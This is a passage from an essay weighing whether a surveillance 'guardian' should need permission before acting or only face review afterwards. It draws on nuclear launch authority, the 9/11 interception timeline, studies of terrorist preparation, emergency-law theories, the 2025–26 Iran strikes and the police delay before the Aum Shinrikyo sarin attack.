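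The deadline for a decision under attack is partly a choice. The hurry comes from wanting to launch silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, and to send the order while the command system still works. Retaliation cannot stop missiles already in the air. Submarines at sea can wait for months, and Blair wanted to rely on them and get rid of the silos. *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* argues that taking missiles off high alert would give more than one person time to take part in the decision. The president could also decide during the attack but set a later hour for the launch. Dumbacher thought the military was unlikely to accept this delay, because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies.

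More time would also help expose false alarms. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that a president who had responded to one within the 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war. In this case the guardian could cause the catastrophe by mistake, so a check that slows it down may prevent more harm than it allows.

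### The hijackings of 11 September

Boston air traffic controllers knew by about 8:25 that hijackers had taken over American Airlines Flight 11. The official procedure for getting military help required several levels of approval, up to the office of the defense secretary, and assumed there would be time for all of them. The controllers skipped it and reached the regional air defense center at 8:38. Its commander asked his superior for permission to launch fighters, and the general told him to go ahead and said "we'd get permission later", according to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. The order to take off came at 8:46, the same minute the plane hit the North Tower. The fighters were 153 miles from New York, and nobody knew where to send them.

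In this case, dropping the check did not save enough time. The controllers' call gave air defenders nine minutes' notice of one hijacked plane and no advance notice of the other three. The delays were worst for United Airlines Flight 93, which was heading for Washington.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:28 | Hijackers attack the crew of Flight 93 |
| 9:34 | Headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the hijacking |
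| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested fighters |
| 9:57 | Passengers start fighting the hijackers |
| 10:03 | The plane crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | The regional air defence centre learns of the hijacking |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney, unaware of the crash, authorizes fighters to engage the plane |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush to confirm the order |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the regional air defence centre |

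The 9/11 Commission estimated that without the crash, the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The air defence centre would have had 6 to 16 minutes' warning, or 39 to 49 if FAA headquarters had passed on what it knew immediately. A two-minute call to the president would have fitted easily into the longer interval and perhaps into the shorter one.

Getting consent was one of the faster steps that morning. Cheney answered, according to his chief of staff, in about the time a batter takes to decide to swing. The order then took at least 16 minutes to reach the air defence centre. Officers there did not pass it to their pilots because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Military officials later maintained that they would have stopped Flight 93, but the Commission was "not so sure".

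A faster system would also have acted faster on mistakes. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard a report of another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. Soon afterwards, fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside the military chain of command, and the lead pilot had permission to decide when to fire. Bush and Cheney both told the Commission they had not known about these fighters.

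The passengers of Flight 93 acted sooner than the military and without anyone's permission. They learned from phone calls that other planes had hit the World Trade Center, and according to one call they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. They attacked 29 minutes after the hijacking began. About six minutes later, the passengers were close to overpowering the hijackers, who crashed the plane about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing everyone on board.

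The passengers were already at the scene, and once they understood the danger, they could act without telling anyone else first. So warning the public can be quicker than sending every report through a guardian. But people on a train would not see a germ the way the passengers could see the hijackers.

### Weeks and months of preparation

Terrorists usually take much longer to prepare an attack than to carry it out. *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2006) looks for patterns in that preparation. The research program began with 60 case studies of incidents in the United States over 25 years, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency.

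The National Institute of Justice reports that international terrorists usually started planning four to six months before an attack. The University of Arkansas' *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* puts the figure at more than six months. The Family, an American environmental group, worked much faster, with 85 per cent of the known preparations for its 21 attacks taking place in the six days before the attack. Smith and Damphousse (2009), in *Patterns of precursor behaviors*, concluded that police have relatively little time to observe and infiltrate environmental cells, although these groups' attacks had also been less deadly.

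These figures are not warning times. The Family did 15 per cent of its known preparation before the last six days, so the first sign may have come earlier. But investigators identified many preparations only after an attack, when they knew what to look for. Looking at a building or shopping at a local store would not have justified a search at the time. The first sign that could justify action may come long after the plot begins, and in some plots there may be no such sign.

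Long plots give police more chances to notice something. International terrorists carried out nearly three times as many preparatory acts per attack as environmental terrorists, according to the National Institute of Justice. If police have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each act, they will notice at least one of ten acts 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of thirty 79 per cent of the time.

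Later researchers divided preparation into phases. *Pathways to Terror* (Freeman, Tucker and Merten, 2010) listed nine, including networking, training, financing and operational planning. *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability* (2015) found seven phases in seven cases of home-grown jihadists in three Western countries. A guardian could match its powers to the phase, for instance by checking public records after a weak early sign and asking for a search warrant after a stronger one. But we cannot tell from seven cases how many innocent people show the same signs.

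The next table compares the checks with the time available in each kind of case. The Flight 93 column assumes that the FAA had notified the air defenders promptly.

| Check and the time it took | Submarine missile (15 minutes) | Flight 93 (39 to 49 minutes) | Six-day plot | Four-month plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a second official (2 minutes) | Only if already on the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
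| Conference of departments (22 minutes) | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent criminal warrant (same day) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Difficult intelligence warrant (months) | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Votes in both chambers (nearly 4 months) | No | No | No | Hardly |

The plot columns overstate the warning time, because they count from the start of preparation rather than from the first usable sign. Still, in most of the plots in these studies, police would have time to get a same-day warrant if they noticed the plot at least a few days before the attack. In the Moussaoui case, agents had 27 days, and they spent far longer judging the evidence and asking other agencies for information than a court would have needed to grant a warrant.

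### If the warning lasts only hours

Bostrom was worried about how long society has to respond after a dangerous technology comes into view, rather than after a single plot begins. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Society might then have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system like his Panopticon would take many years to build.

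For international agreements, Bostrom thought the interval could be negative, meaning that governments would have to act before everyone could see the danger. Some people might deny the danger, and those who understood it might not be able to explain it without helping attackers. Even when a danger is obvious, agreement can take decades. Most people recognized the threat of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament.

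Bostrom therefore suggested that governments could build powers of surveillance and interception in advance and leave them largely unused until an emergency, which is known as standby capacity. The legislature could spend years debating such a system before an emergency arose. It could also decide in advance who must consent to switching the system on, so that in an emergency the guardian would only have to phone those people for their consent.

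But people who write rules in advance can plan for the wrong threat. The hijacking procedure in force on 11 September 2001 required fighters to follow five miles behind the plane and report anything unusual. It had no provision for intercepting a plane that hijackers meant to crash.

Someone who thinks existing checks are enough can reply that a quick attack often takes a long time to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo spent years developing weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway. Even after the blogger's post, if an attacker needed four months to make the weapon, the police would have up to four months to find him. The government would also have time to restrict materials or prepare a defence, though not to build a Panopticon.

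This reply fails if the technology removes the need for preparation. Bostrom imagined "very easy nukes", which anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Even a same-day warrant would then come too late, and a second official would have to respond within minutes of the first sign that someone was making one.

It also fails if the preparation looks innocent. Someone who spends four months buying ordinary things may give no grounds for a search until the last day. An attacker may also have finished most of the preparation before the technology appeared. A trained biologist with a working laboratory, for instance, might need only the instructions.

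A third problem is the number of cases. The earlier example of 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, with 100 innocent people flagged for each plotter, produces 808,000 cases. If they all came up in the same week and a judge spent an hour on each, the courts would need 20,200 judges working 40 hours. If they were spread over 50 weeks, the courts would need about 400. So a check that can easily be finished in time for one plot may take too long when there are thousands at once, even if each plot takes months to prepare.

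### Whether AI changes the timing

AI could help attackers prepare faster and help guardians detect them sooner. In a 2025 essay, AEI argued that AI would shorten preparation, contrasting the Unabomber, who spent 17 years making bombs in a Montana shack, with successors who could get forbidden knowledge from AI models. But the 17 years covered a series of bombings, not the preparation for one. The essay also did not measure how much time AI saves an attacker, so the contrast is weak evidence about warning time.

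The evidence on detection is also thin. The bulk data analysis Ball described may save investigators time once they have a suspect, but it is less useful for finding one. In nuclear early warning, Dumbacher thought the main danger was that AI would feed inaccurate information into the command system, and that good training data would be hard to produce. Fake videos could also mislead leaders during a crisis. People would then need more time to judge whether a warning was real, even if detection were faster.

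Even if AI sped up the attacker and the guardian by the same factor, it would leave less time for human checks. Suppose a plot gives ten days' warning, and the guardian needs six days to detect it, assess it and intervene. That leaves four days for authorization, which is enough for a warrant that takes one day. If AI makes the plot and the guardian's steps ten times faster, the warning lasts 24 hours and those steps take about 14, which leaves less than ten hours for a warrant that still takes a day. The judge would keep the original four days only if AI saved the guardian as many days as it saved the attacker. If the warning fell from ten days to five, for example, the guardian would have to do six days' work in one.

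## Permission before acting or accountability afterwards

A guardian that has no time to ask a judge for permission can still answer to one afterwards. Later review uses up no warning time, but it can't prevent an unjustified search, as refusing a warrant can. A judge who reviews the search later can only keep the evidence out of court, award compensation or punish the agents. However, officials don't ask permission to ignore a warning, so only later review can deal with that failure, as the Inspector General's review of the Moussaoui case did.

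### What each kind of check can correct

Economists have compared two ways to handle ordinary accidents, such as those at a factory: regulating safety in advance and letting injured people sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better: whether officials or the factory know more about the risk, whether the factory could pay for all the harm, whether its victims would actually sue, and how much each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he concluded that neither is always better. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and a lawsuit is a weaker threat if the factory might never face it or could not pay. Using both usually works better than relying on one.

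The same reasoning applies to a guardian. Suppose an agent's illegal search does $1 million of harm and has a one in ten chance of being discovered. The penalty would have to be $10 million for the agent's expected payment to equal the harm. If he owns $200,000, his expected payment is at most $20,000, or 2 per cent of the harm. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but a secret guardian can weaken any deterrent by making discovery less likely.

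Prior approval doesn't depend on catching anyone afterwards. But it works badly when time is short or when the judge knows less than the applicant, as with the Carter Page wiretaps. It can also take more work than later review, because a judge has to consider every request instead of only the disputed ones.

Shavell's four factors omit whether the harm is irreversible, which matters a great deal here. A later penalty can deter officials and repair damage, but if the victim is dead it can only deter. If a guardian started a nuclear war by mistake, there might be no court left to impose a penalty, so the threat of punishment would hardly deter anyone either.

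### Acting first and applying within a week

American surveillance law combines the two. The emergency procedure for wiretaps appears in the U.S. Code, under the heading *Issuance of order*, and works as follows:

1. The attorney general decides that agents need to start before they could get a court order, and that the facts would justify an ordinary order.
2. When giving permission, the attorney general or a deputy tells a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.
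3. Agents follow the usual rules limiting what they may keep and share.
4. The attorney general applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
5. Without an order, the agents must stop once they have the information they wanted, once the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
6. If no judge approves, the government may not use the results in any court, agency or legislative committee. It also may not use what it learned about an American without that person's consent, unless the attorney general finds that the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

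Telling the judge at the start is a small step, but it stops the government from waiting to see what a wiretap produces before deciding whether to disclose it. The final rule is also well designed because it denies an abusive official most of what they would want, such as evidence against an opponent, while letting agents act on news of a planned attack.

But the attorney general both decides which information points to a threat and checks whether officials obey the ban on using the rest, which is a weak check by Publius's standard. The ban also cannot make agents forget what they have heard.

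The procedure removes the wait for a judge without lowering the standard of proof. A similar procedure exists for physical searches, but it would not have solved the problem headquarters saw in the Moussaoui case, a lack of evidence tying him to a recognized foreign power.

### Breaking the law openly

Some emergencies may call for acts that no judge could approve. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) imagined police holding someone who had planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall, certain that only torture would reveal where it was. He expected the police to use torture whatever the law said. A law that allowed torture in emergencies could be manipulated, and the exception could spread into ordinary police work.

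He therefore wanted to keep the ban absolute. An official who breaks it must say so publicly and accept the risk of punishment. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to condemn or ratify the act. Legislators can grant immunity, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and voters can re-elect the official. The victim might receive compensation even if the public approves.

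Gross illustrated the idea with the case of Captain George Little. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams also ordered the navy to seize ships coming from those ports. Little helped capture the Flying Fish, a merchant ship sailing from France under the Danish flag. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal and that Little owed damages. Congress repaid him in 1807.

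The case worked out well partly because the capture was public, the damage could be measured in money, and Congress could afford to pay for it. A secret search or a killing lacks at least one of these features.

Gross listed several objections himself. Officials who get away with breaking the law may do it again, and citizens may copy them. A majority will often approve of measures that harm an isolated group, as Weingast's game would predict. An official who is allowed to break any law in an emergency might also break the rule that requires confessing afterwards.

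Gross replied that officials would hesitate because they could not be sure of forgiveness. Suppose an official who confesses loses 10 units if the public refuses to ratify. If the public ratifies 90 per cent of the time in a real emergency but only 20 per cent of the time in a weak case, the expected loss from confessing is 1 unit in the emergency and 8 in the weak case. The official would therefore act mainly in real emergencies.

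But if only one hidden act in ten is discovered, hiding the weak case means an expected loss of 0.8 units, less than an honest official expects to lose by confessing in a real emergency. To make hiding a weak case as bad as confessing it, the penalty for a discovered secret would have to be 80 units, even if the public never forgave it. So the model works only if someone can find out what the guardian has done without relying on a confession.

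Gross noted that presidents since Lincoln have almost always claimed that the Constitution gives them emergency powers, which is easier than admitting to breaking the law.

### Emergencies that need growing majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) preferred to make emergency powers legal but hard to keep. He feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack leads to harsher laws that outlast the panic. Under his plan, the government could detain suspects without the usual evidence for a short time after an attack. A simple majority of the legislature could keep the emergency going for two or three months. Extending it would take a 60 per cent vote for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every two months from then on.

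Under Ackerman's plan, an emergency ends unless the government wins new votes to extend it, and after six or seven months, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could block an extension. Under Germany's constitution, by contrast, the most serious kind of emergency, a "state of defence", continues until both houses vote to end it.

He also gave the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and complete, immediate access to documents. At each renewal vote, legislators would therefore review the past two months as well as decide whether to authorize the next two. When the emergency ended, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report.

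In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) objected that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Ackerman expected politicians to win public approval after an attack by disregarding civil liberties, but his remedy depends on the same politicians respecting the rising majorities. This problem is serious in the United States, where Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute because he thought a constitutional amendment had no chance. A frightened Congress could repeal that statute without an 80 per cent vote.

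Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were wary of any talk of setting the Constitution aside in emergencies, even to protect it from distortion. That criticism applies to Gross at least as much as to Ackerman.

Ackerman meant his plan for attacks that cause panic but do not threaten the state's existence. If a black ball made the danger permanent, a guardian that prevented every attack would gradually lose the votes it needed, because legislators would see no attacks. Requiring rising majorities therefore suits powers that a country should need only briefly, such as mass detention, better than it suits the routine monitoring of laboratories.

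### Leaving the decision to the executive

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticized the view that courts should enforce constitutional rules just as strictly in an emergency as in normal times. In their 2007 book, *Terror in the Balance*, they argued that the executive should have wide latitude to trade liberty for security, and that judges should not second-guess its decisions.

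As the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, summarized their reasoning, governments make mistakes no more often in a crisis than at other times, but courts are more likely than usual to strike the wrong balance, so courts should defer to the government until the crisis is over. This resembles Shavell's point about knowledge, since judges rarely know as much about a threat as the officials fighting it.

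Even if officials make mistakes at the same rate in a crisis as in normal times, each mistake may do more harm because they have greater powers. Posner and Vermeule's argument also assumes that rules get in the way of good decisions, which the political theorist Stephen Holmes disputes. Their argument could support letting a guardian act without a warrant in an emergency, but it gives little reason to exempt the guardian from review afterwards, when judges have time to study the evidence.

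An official can also invent or exaggerate an emergency. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe this has happened. To find out, though, judges need to look at the facts before deciding whether to defer.

### Hijacked airliners in Germany

After the 11 September attacks, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and force was the only way to avert an immediate danger. The law took effect in January 2005. According to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes*, President Horst Köhler signed it but urged the Federal Constitutional Court to review it.

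The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck it down for two reasons. The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons against a disaster of this kind, and shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and human dignity. The court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, said the protection of dignity was strict and allowed no infringement.

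The ruling shows how a check can apply to an emergency that lasts only minutes. The judges settled the question years in advance, so obeying their answer during a hijacking takes none of the warning time. However, they had to decide without knowing the facts of any future hijacking.

Given those facts, following the rule could let thousands of people on the ground die along with passengers who were about to die anyway. Papier's principle does not depend on how many people are on the ground, so it would presumably also protect an airliner carrying a germ that could kill millions. Someone who judges rules only by the number of lives they save would not accept this.

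But the officials giving the order may be wrong about the plane, as Cheney was about the medical helicopter on 11 September. If a pilot shot down an airliner by mistake, everyone would find out, so secrecy would not weaken the penalty. Yet no penalty could bring back the passengers or deter an official who believed the plane was a weapon.

Under Gross's model, a German minister could still break the rule and ask the public for forgiveness. This keeps the law clear, and the risk of prison might make the minister demand better evidence. Neither effect would help passengers the minister had killed by mistake. Ackerman's renewal votes would come far too late for any hijacking, and deference to the executive would leave passengers with only the minister's judgment to protect them.

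### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On the evening of 21 June 2025, American forces attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration had told members of Congress "after the planes were safely out", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth says congressional leaders told of US attack on Iran* (2025). The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into action and limits unauthorized action to 60 days. President Trump sent his letter on 23 June. Officials briefed Congress three days later, according to AP's *Trump officials give their first classified briefing to Congress* (2025).

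Lawmakers disagreed about whether the strikes were legal. According to PolitiFact (2025), the Republican congressman Thomas Massie called them unconstitutional, while Vice President JD Vance said the country was at war with Iran's nuclear program, not with Iran. The administration disclosed the strikes but maintained that they were lawful, so it did not seek the ratification from Congress that Gross would require. On 27 June, the Senate rejected a resolution that would have required approval for further attacks. That vote neither approved nor condemned the strikes already carried out.

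The administration handled two later operations differently. The main group it could inform in secret was the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, June 2025 | No notice to the Gang of Eight as a group | Word to members once the planes were out; letter within 48 hours; classified briefing on 26 June |
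| Venezuela, January 2026 | No notice | Briefing for the Gang of Eight two days later |
| Iran, February 2026 | Hour-long briefing four days earlier; calls that reached seven of the eight | Notice to the Armed Services Committees once the strikes had begun |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that warning lawmakers about the Venezuela operation could have endangered it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*. After the 2026 attack on Iran, NOTUS reported, he told reporters that the administration could not notify all 535 members of Congress. But the briefing four days before that attack suggests that a president can tell eight lawmakers and still carry out the operation. This evidence is limited because officials were already publicly hinting at an attack, and surprise may have mattered more in June 2025.

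Notice also gave the eight no power to refuse. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the eight, called the 2026 campaign a war of choice, according to OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress* (2026), but his objection did not stop it.

Congress struggled to judge the June 2025 strikes even afterwards. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reported extremely severe damage at all three sites. The Israeli military initially thought the Fordow site had partly survived, and some reports suggested that Iran had moved some of its uranium beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2025) noted that experts still disagreed about whether strikes could set the program back permanently, especially if they made Iran's leaders want a bomb more. Much of the evidence was underground in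 a hostile country, so lawmakers depended heavily on the executive they were reviewing.

The War Powers Resolution, like the emergency wiretap procedure, lets the government act first and report soon afterwards. But the president sends Congress a letter, whereas the attorney general has to ask a judge for permission. The resolution's 60-day limit can stop a long war but not a raid that ends the same night. When the president attacked Iran again in February 2026, Congress took almost four months to pass a resolution against that war. Review after the first attack had done little to make Congress's consent necessary for the second.

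### Which actions can wait for review

Whether to act first depends on what a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the guardian's suspicion is right, *H* the harm an attack would cause, and *d* the extra chance that the attack succeeds if the guardian has to seek permission. Let *R* be the harm from a mistaken action that nobody can repair, and *c* the share of mistaken actions that the approver would have stopped. Acting first does less expected harm if

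*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *R*

Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent, *d* is 5 per cent, *c* is one-half and an attack would kill 1,000 people. Seeking permission then adds 0.5 expected deaths. If the action is holding a parcel for a day, *R* is close to zero, and the guardian should hold it first and explain later. If the action is shooting down a plane carrying 100 people, acting first adds 49.5 expected deaths, so the guardian should wait for permission.

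If the attack would kill a billion people, however, seeking permission adds 500,000 expected deaths, and shooting at once is better under the formula. Shooting at once would still be better if the suspicion had only slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right. At such stakes, counting expected deaths puts almost no limit on a guardian that supplies its own estimate of the danger. This is a reason to have someone else confirm the estimate before an irreversible act, even if there is time only to ask an official who is already on the line.

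| Action | What can correct a mistake | When permission should come |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a parcel | Releasing it and paying for the delay | Afterwards |
| Wiretapping for a few days | Stopping, deleting and barring use, if a judge knew from the start | Within days |
| Detaining a suspect | Release and payment, though nobody can return the lost time | Within hours, and before each extension |
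| Searching in secret without a record | Nothing, if nobody finds out | Before |
| Shooting down an airliner or launching a nuclear first strike | Nothing | Before, from a second official or under a rule made in advance |

Building the guardian is itself one of the actions that need permission first. Gross pointed out that agencies and powers created for a crisis often outlast it. A legislature that voted on a surveillance network after it was built would be deciding about an organization that already had staff, a budget and files on the legislators.

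## Aum Shinrikyo and what police restraint cost

Police who wait for permission or better evidence can act too late. In November 1994, Japanese police confirmed traces of the nerve gas sarin beside a compound of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group with about 10,000 members in Japan. They planned to raid the compound on 22 March 1995. On the morning of 20 March, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

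A supporter of a stronger guardian can argue that legal restraint led to deaths in this case. Whether it did depends on how much of the delay the law caused and how much came from choices the police were free to make differently.

### Warnings before the subway attack

Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga school in 1984. In March 1989 it applied to become a religious corporation, which would make it a legal person. The law gave officials almost no discretion to refuse, as the legal scholar Yasuhiro Okudaira explained in *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan*. The governor of Tokyo rejected the paperwork at first and took time to consider complaints from citizens. Followers demonstrated outside his offices and Aum sued him, and in August he gave in. Within 18 months of gaining this status, Aum had started more than 60 lawsuits, according to Schreiber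 (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*

In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who wanted their relatives back, along with his wife and baby son. The killers hid the bodies but left an Aum badge in the home. A follower tipped off the police, but they did not solve the case until members confessed in 1995.

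Other complaints led nowhere. In 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo's Koto ward complained about fumes from an Aum building, where members were trying unsuccessfully to spread anthrax. Police took samples, but according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In April 1994, lawyers who opposed the group told police in Kanagawa, the prefecture where the Sakamotos had lived, that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons.

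On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory for judges. Three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum fell ill, and the court postponed the ruling. Less than two weeks later, people living near Aum's compound in the village of Kamikuishiki complained of a strong smell. Aum members turned the police away at the gate, and the police did not pursue the matter, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

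Within weeks, the police had better leads. They traced a purchase of chemicals that could be used to make sarin to an Aum affiliate, and noticed that a judge hearing the Aum lawsuit was among the injured. In October a detective posing as a hiker collected soil near the compound.

### The 124 days

Takashi Kakimi oversaw the investigation as head of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau and said little about it publicly for almost three decades. He then gave a series of interviews, which The Asahi Shimbun reported in *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025), and published a book. Most of the dates below come from his account.

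| Date | What happened | Days until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1994 | The police laboratory reports sarin residue in the soil | 124 |
| 25 November | Kakimi's bureau plans to start searching within two to three months, using 600 investigators | 115 |
| 15 December | Police leaders meet for an hour and decide that a search is premature | 95 |
| 1 January 1995 | The Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reports the residue | 78 |
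| 24 February | The bureau decides to search in early March, now with about 3,000 investigators | 24 |
| 28 February | Members kidnap a notary office employee in Tokyo, who dies in their hands | 20 |
| 17 March | National and Tokyo police effectively settle on 22 March | 3 |
| 18 March | Asahara learns of the likely raid and orders an attack | 2 |
| 19 March | Senior officers meet again and disagree about the arrangements | 1 |

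Under the November plan, police would first have carried out a search as part of the case of a former nurse confined in Yamanashi, the prefecture where the compound stood. They would then have carried out a wider search over the confinement of an innkeeper from Miyazaki, in the south. On that timetable, the first search would have taken place between 25 January and 25 February, at least 23 days before the attack.

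The timing of the attack was deliberate. The Senate subcommittee's staff learned that Japanese police had evidence that Aum's leaders hoped it would disrupt the investigation and give them time to flee or destroy evidence. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the source for the 18 March entry, gives the same motive as probable.

Death tolls for the subway attack differ, mainly because some victims died later. The Senate report counted 12 dead in 1995. The official figure became 13, with more than 5,800 injured. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by the Public Security Intelligence Agency, bases the injury count on payments under a law to help Aum's victims. The Kanagawa police report a 14th death in March 2020. The death toll in Matsumoto rose from seven to eight. Trial records list about 140 injured there, while newspapers report more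 than 600, presumably because prosecutors counted only the victims they needed for their case. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts the total killed by Aum at 27.

### Why the police waited

Kakimi said the police had too little evidence to arrest anyone in the two confinement cases. But police often search a building to find evidence for an arrest, and he conceded that they could have searched before finishing their investigations, because they suspected sarin was there. According to an account on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, six cases could have supported a raid by the end of 1994, although the legal basis for searching every Aum site was weak.

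Police leaders therefore had to choose between searching a few buildings, which risked warning everyone in the others, and waiting until they could justify searching all of them. The Tokyo police wanted to search the Tokyo sites early, while the national agency insisted on searching Kamikuishiki at the same time. The national agency's approach was sensible for seizing all the evidence, but less so for stopping an attack that might come at any time.

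The law on searches was also fairly permissive. Japanese police had a notorious practice of getting a warrant for a minor offence to look for evidence of a serious one, and the Supreme Court was reluctant to limit it, as Okudaira noted. In March, police named the kidnapping of the notary office employee on the warrant, although they also expected to find a sarin plant.

Yukihiko Inoue, who led the Tokyo police in 1995, later said that investigating religious groups had been taboo. Tatsuo Kainaka, a former senior prosecutor, said investigators and the media had noticed suspicious things about Aum but feared being accused of religious persecution. *The State's Will in the Mass Aum Executions* (Fujita, 2018) collects both statements. The fear went back to the years before 1945, when the government arrested preachers and believers of several faiths and imprisoned some of them.

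But the law did not exempt religious groups from investigation. Police had searched Aum's sites and arrested members in October 1990 for violating a law on land use. Lawyers who had fought the group for years concluded that Japan's existing laws were sufficient and that it lacked only the will to enforce them against religious groups as vigorously as against anyone else. They argued that a proper investigation of the innkeeper's abduction would most likely have prevented the subway attack. By their account, police and prosecutors had ignored his family's pleas because his daughter, a follower, was with him. These lawyers had reason to be angry with the police, but Inoue and Kainaka, who did not, also described an unwritten taboo rather than a legal bar.

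Each of Japan's prefectures has its own police force, and at first only a few forces had cases against Aum. The Tokyo force had the detectives and equipment for a large raid but officially had no Aum crime to investigate. A former head of its homicide division told a newspaper that he had therefore looked into Aum secretly. Takaji Kunimatsu, the national police chief at the time, called jurisdiction a shackle.

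The police partly created this obstacle themselves. The fumes that neighbors had complained about in 1993 came from a building in Tokyo, so testing the samples might have given the Tokyo force a case of its own. The Senate report also lists a November 1994 break-in at the Tokyo police department, where members tried to steal driving licence data, though the police may not have known who was responsible.

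After the Matsumoto attack, the local police fixed on an innocent resident who kept chemicals at home. It later turned out that none of the chemicals could have produced the gas. According to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book, this focus hindered the search for other explanations. It probably delayed the case against Aum in the summer of 1994, but it doesn't explain what happened after 16 November. The mistake is also a warning against loosening the rules, because if police had been free to act on suspicion alone in July 1994, they would probably have acted against the wrong man.

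Police leaders feared that officers would die if they raided a sarin plant. The Tokyo police had ordered protective suits after the Matsumoto attack, but the first 64 arrived only on 18 March, one of the force's equipment officers recalled. The army prepared 400 sets of masks and protective clothing that same day, and on 19 March it spent about half a day training 400 riot police to use them. The police could presumably have had the same help in December if they had asked for it then.

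**Members inside the police.** Kakimi disclosed that six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so one of them may have warned the group about the raid. The Senate staff also found that Aum had infiltrated the police and the military. Kunimatsu survived a shooting on 30 March 1995. According to McCarthy (1996), an officer who belonged to Aum later confessed to having tried to kill him, and a superior did not report the confession. The shooting remains unsolved. Asahara could have learned that a raid was coming without a spy, because a weekly magazine dated 23 March, but on sale a week earlier, reported that police were preparing a major raid, probably by early May.

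Making or possessing sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan in 1994, so the residue in the soil did not automatically give police grounds for an arrest. But police could still investigate the killings in Matsumoto, and preparing for murder was a crime. A court later sentenced Asahara to death on charges that included it. To use that charge before the Tokyo attack, police would have needed evidence that somebody meant to kill with the gas.

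The underlying problem was that the police underestimated the danger. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times. Another former head of the Tokyo police said the police had known Aum was suspicious but had not thought it capable of large-scale terrorism. These are recollections by officials with reputations to protect, and some of the blame they put on jurisdiction and religion also excuses them. Kakimi's account is more credible than most because he had access to police records and said he felt responsible for the "indecision".

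### Which rule would have brought the raid forward

Abolishing the warrant requirement would probably have changed little. The officials who explained the delay attributed it to their evidence, their jurisdiction and their own caution, not to a judge's refusal. Police leaders decided on 15 December that a search was premature, and they could have made the same decision without a warrant requirement. Detection was complete by 16 November, and police spent most of the remaining warning time judging the evidence and preparing the raid rather than waiting for outside consent.

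A law against making sarin would have helped more. The residue would then have been evidence of a crime at a particular place, and police could have asked to search the plant without relying on the confinement cases. But they would still have needed more officers and protective clothing.

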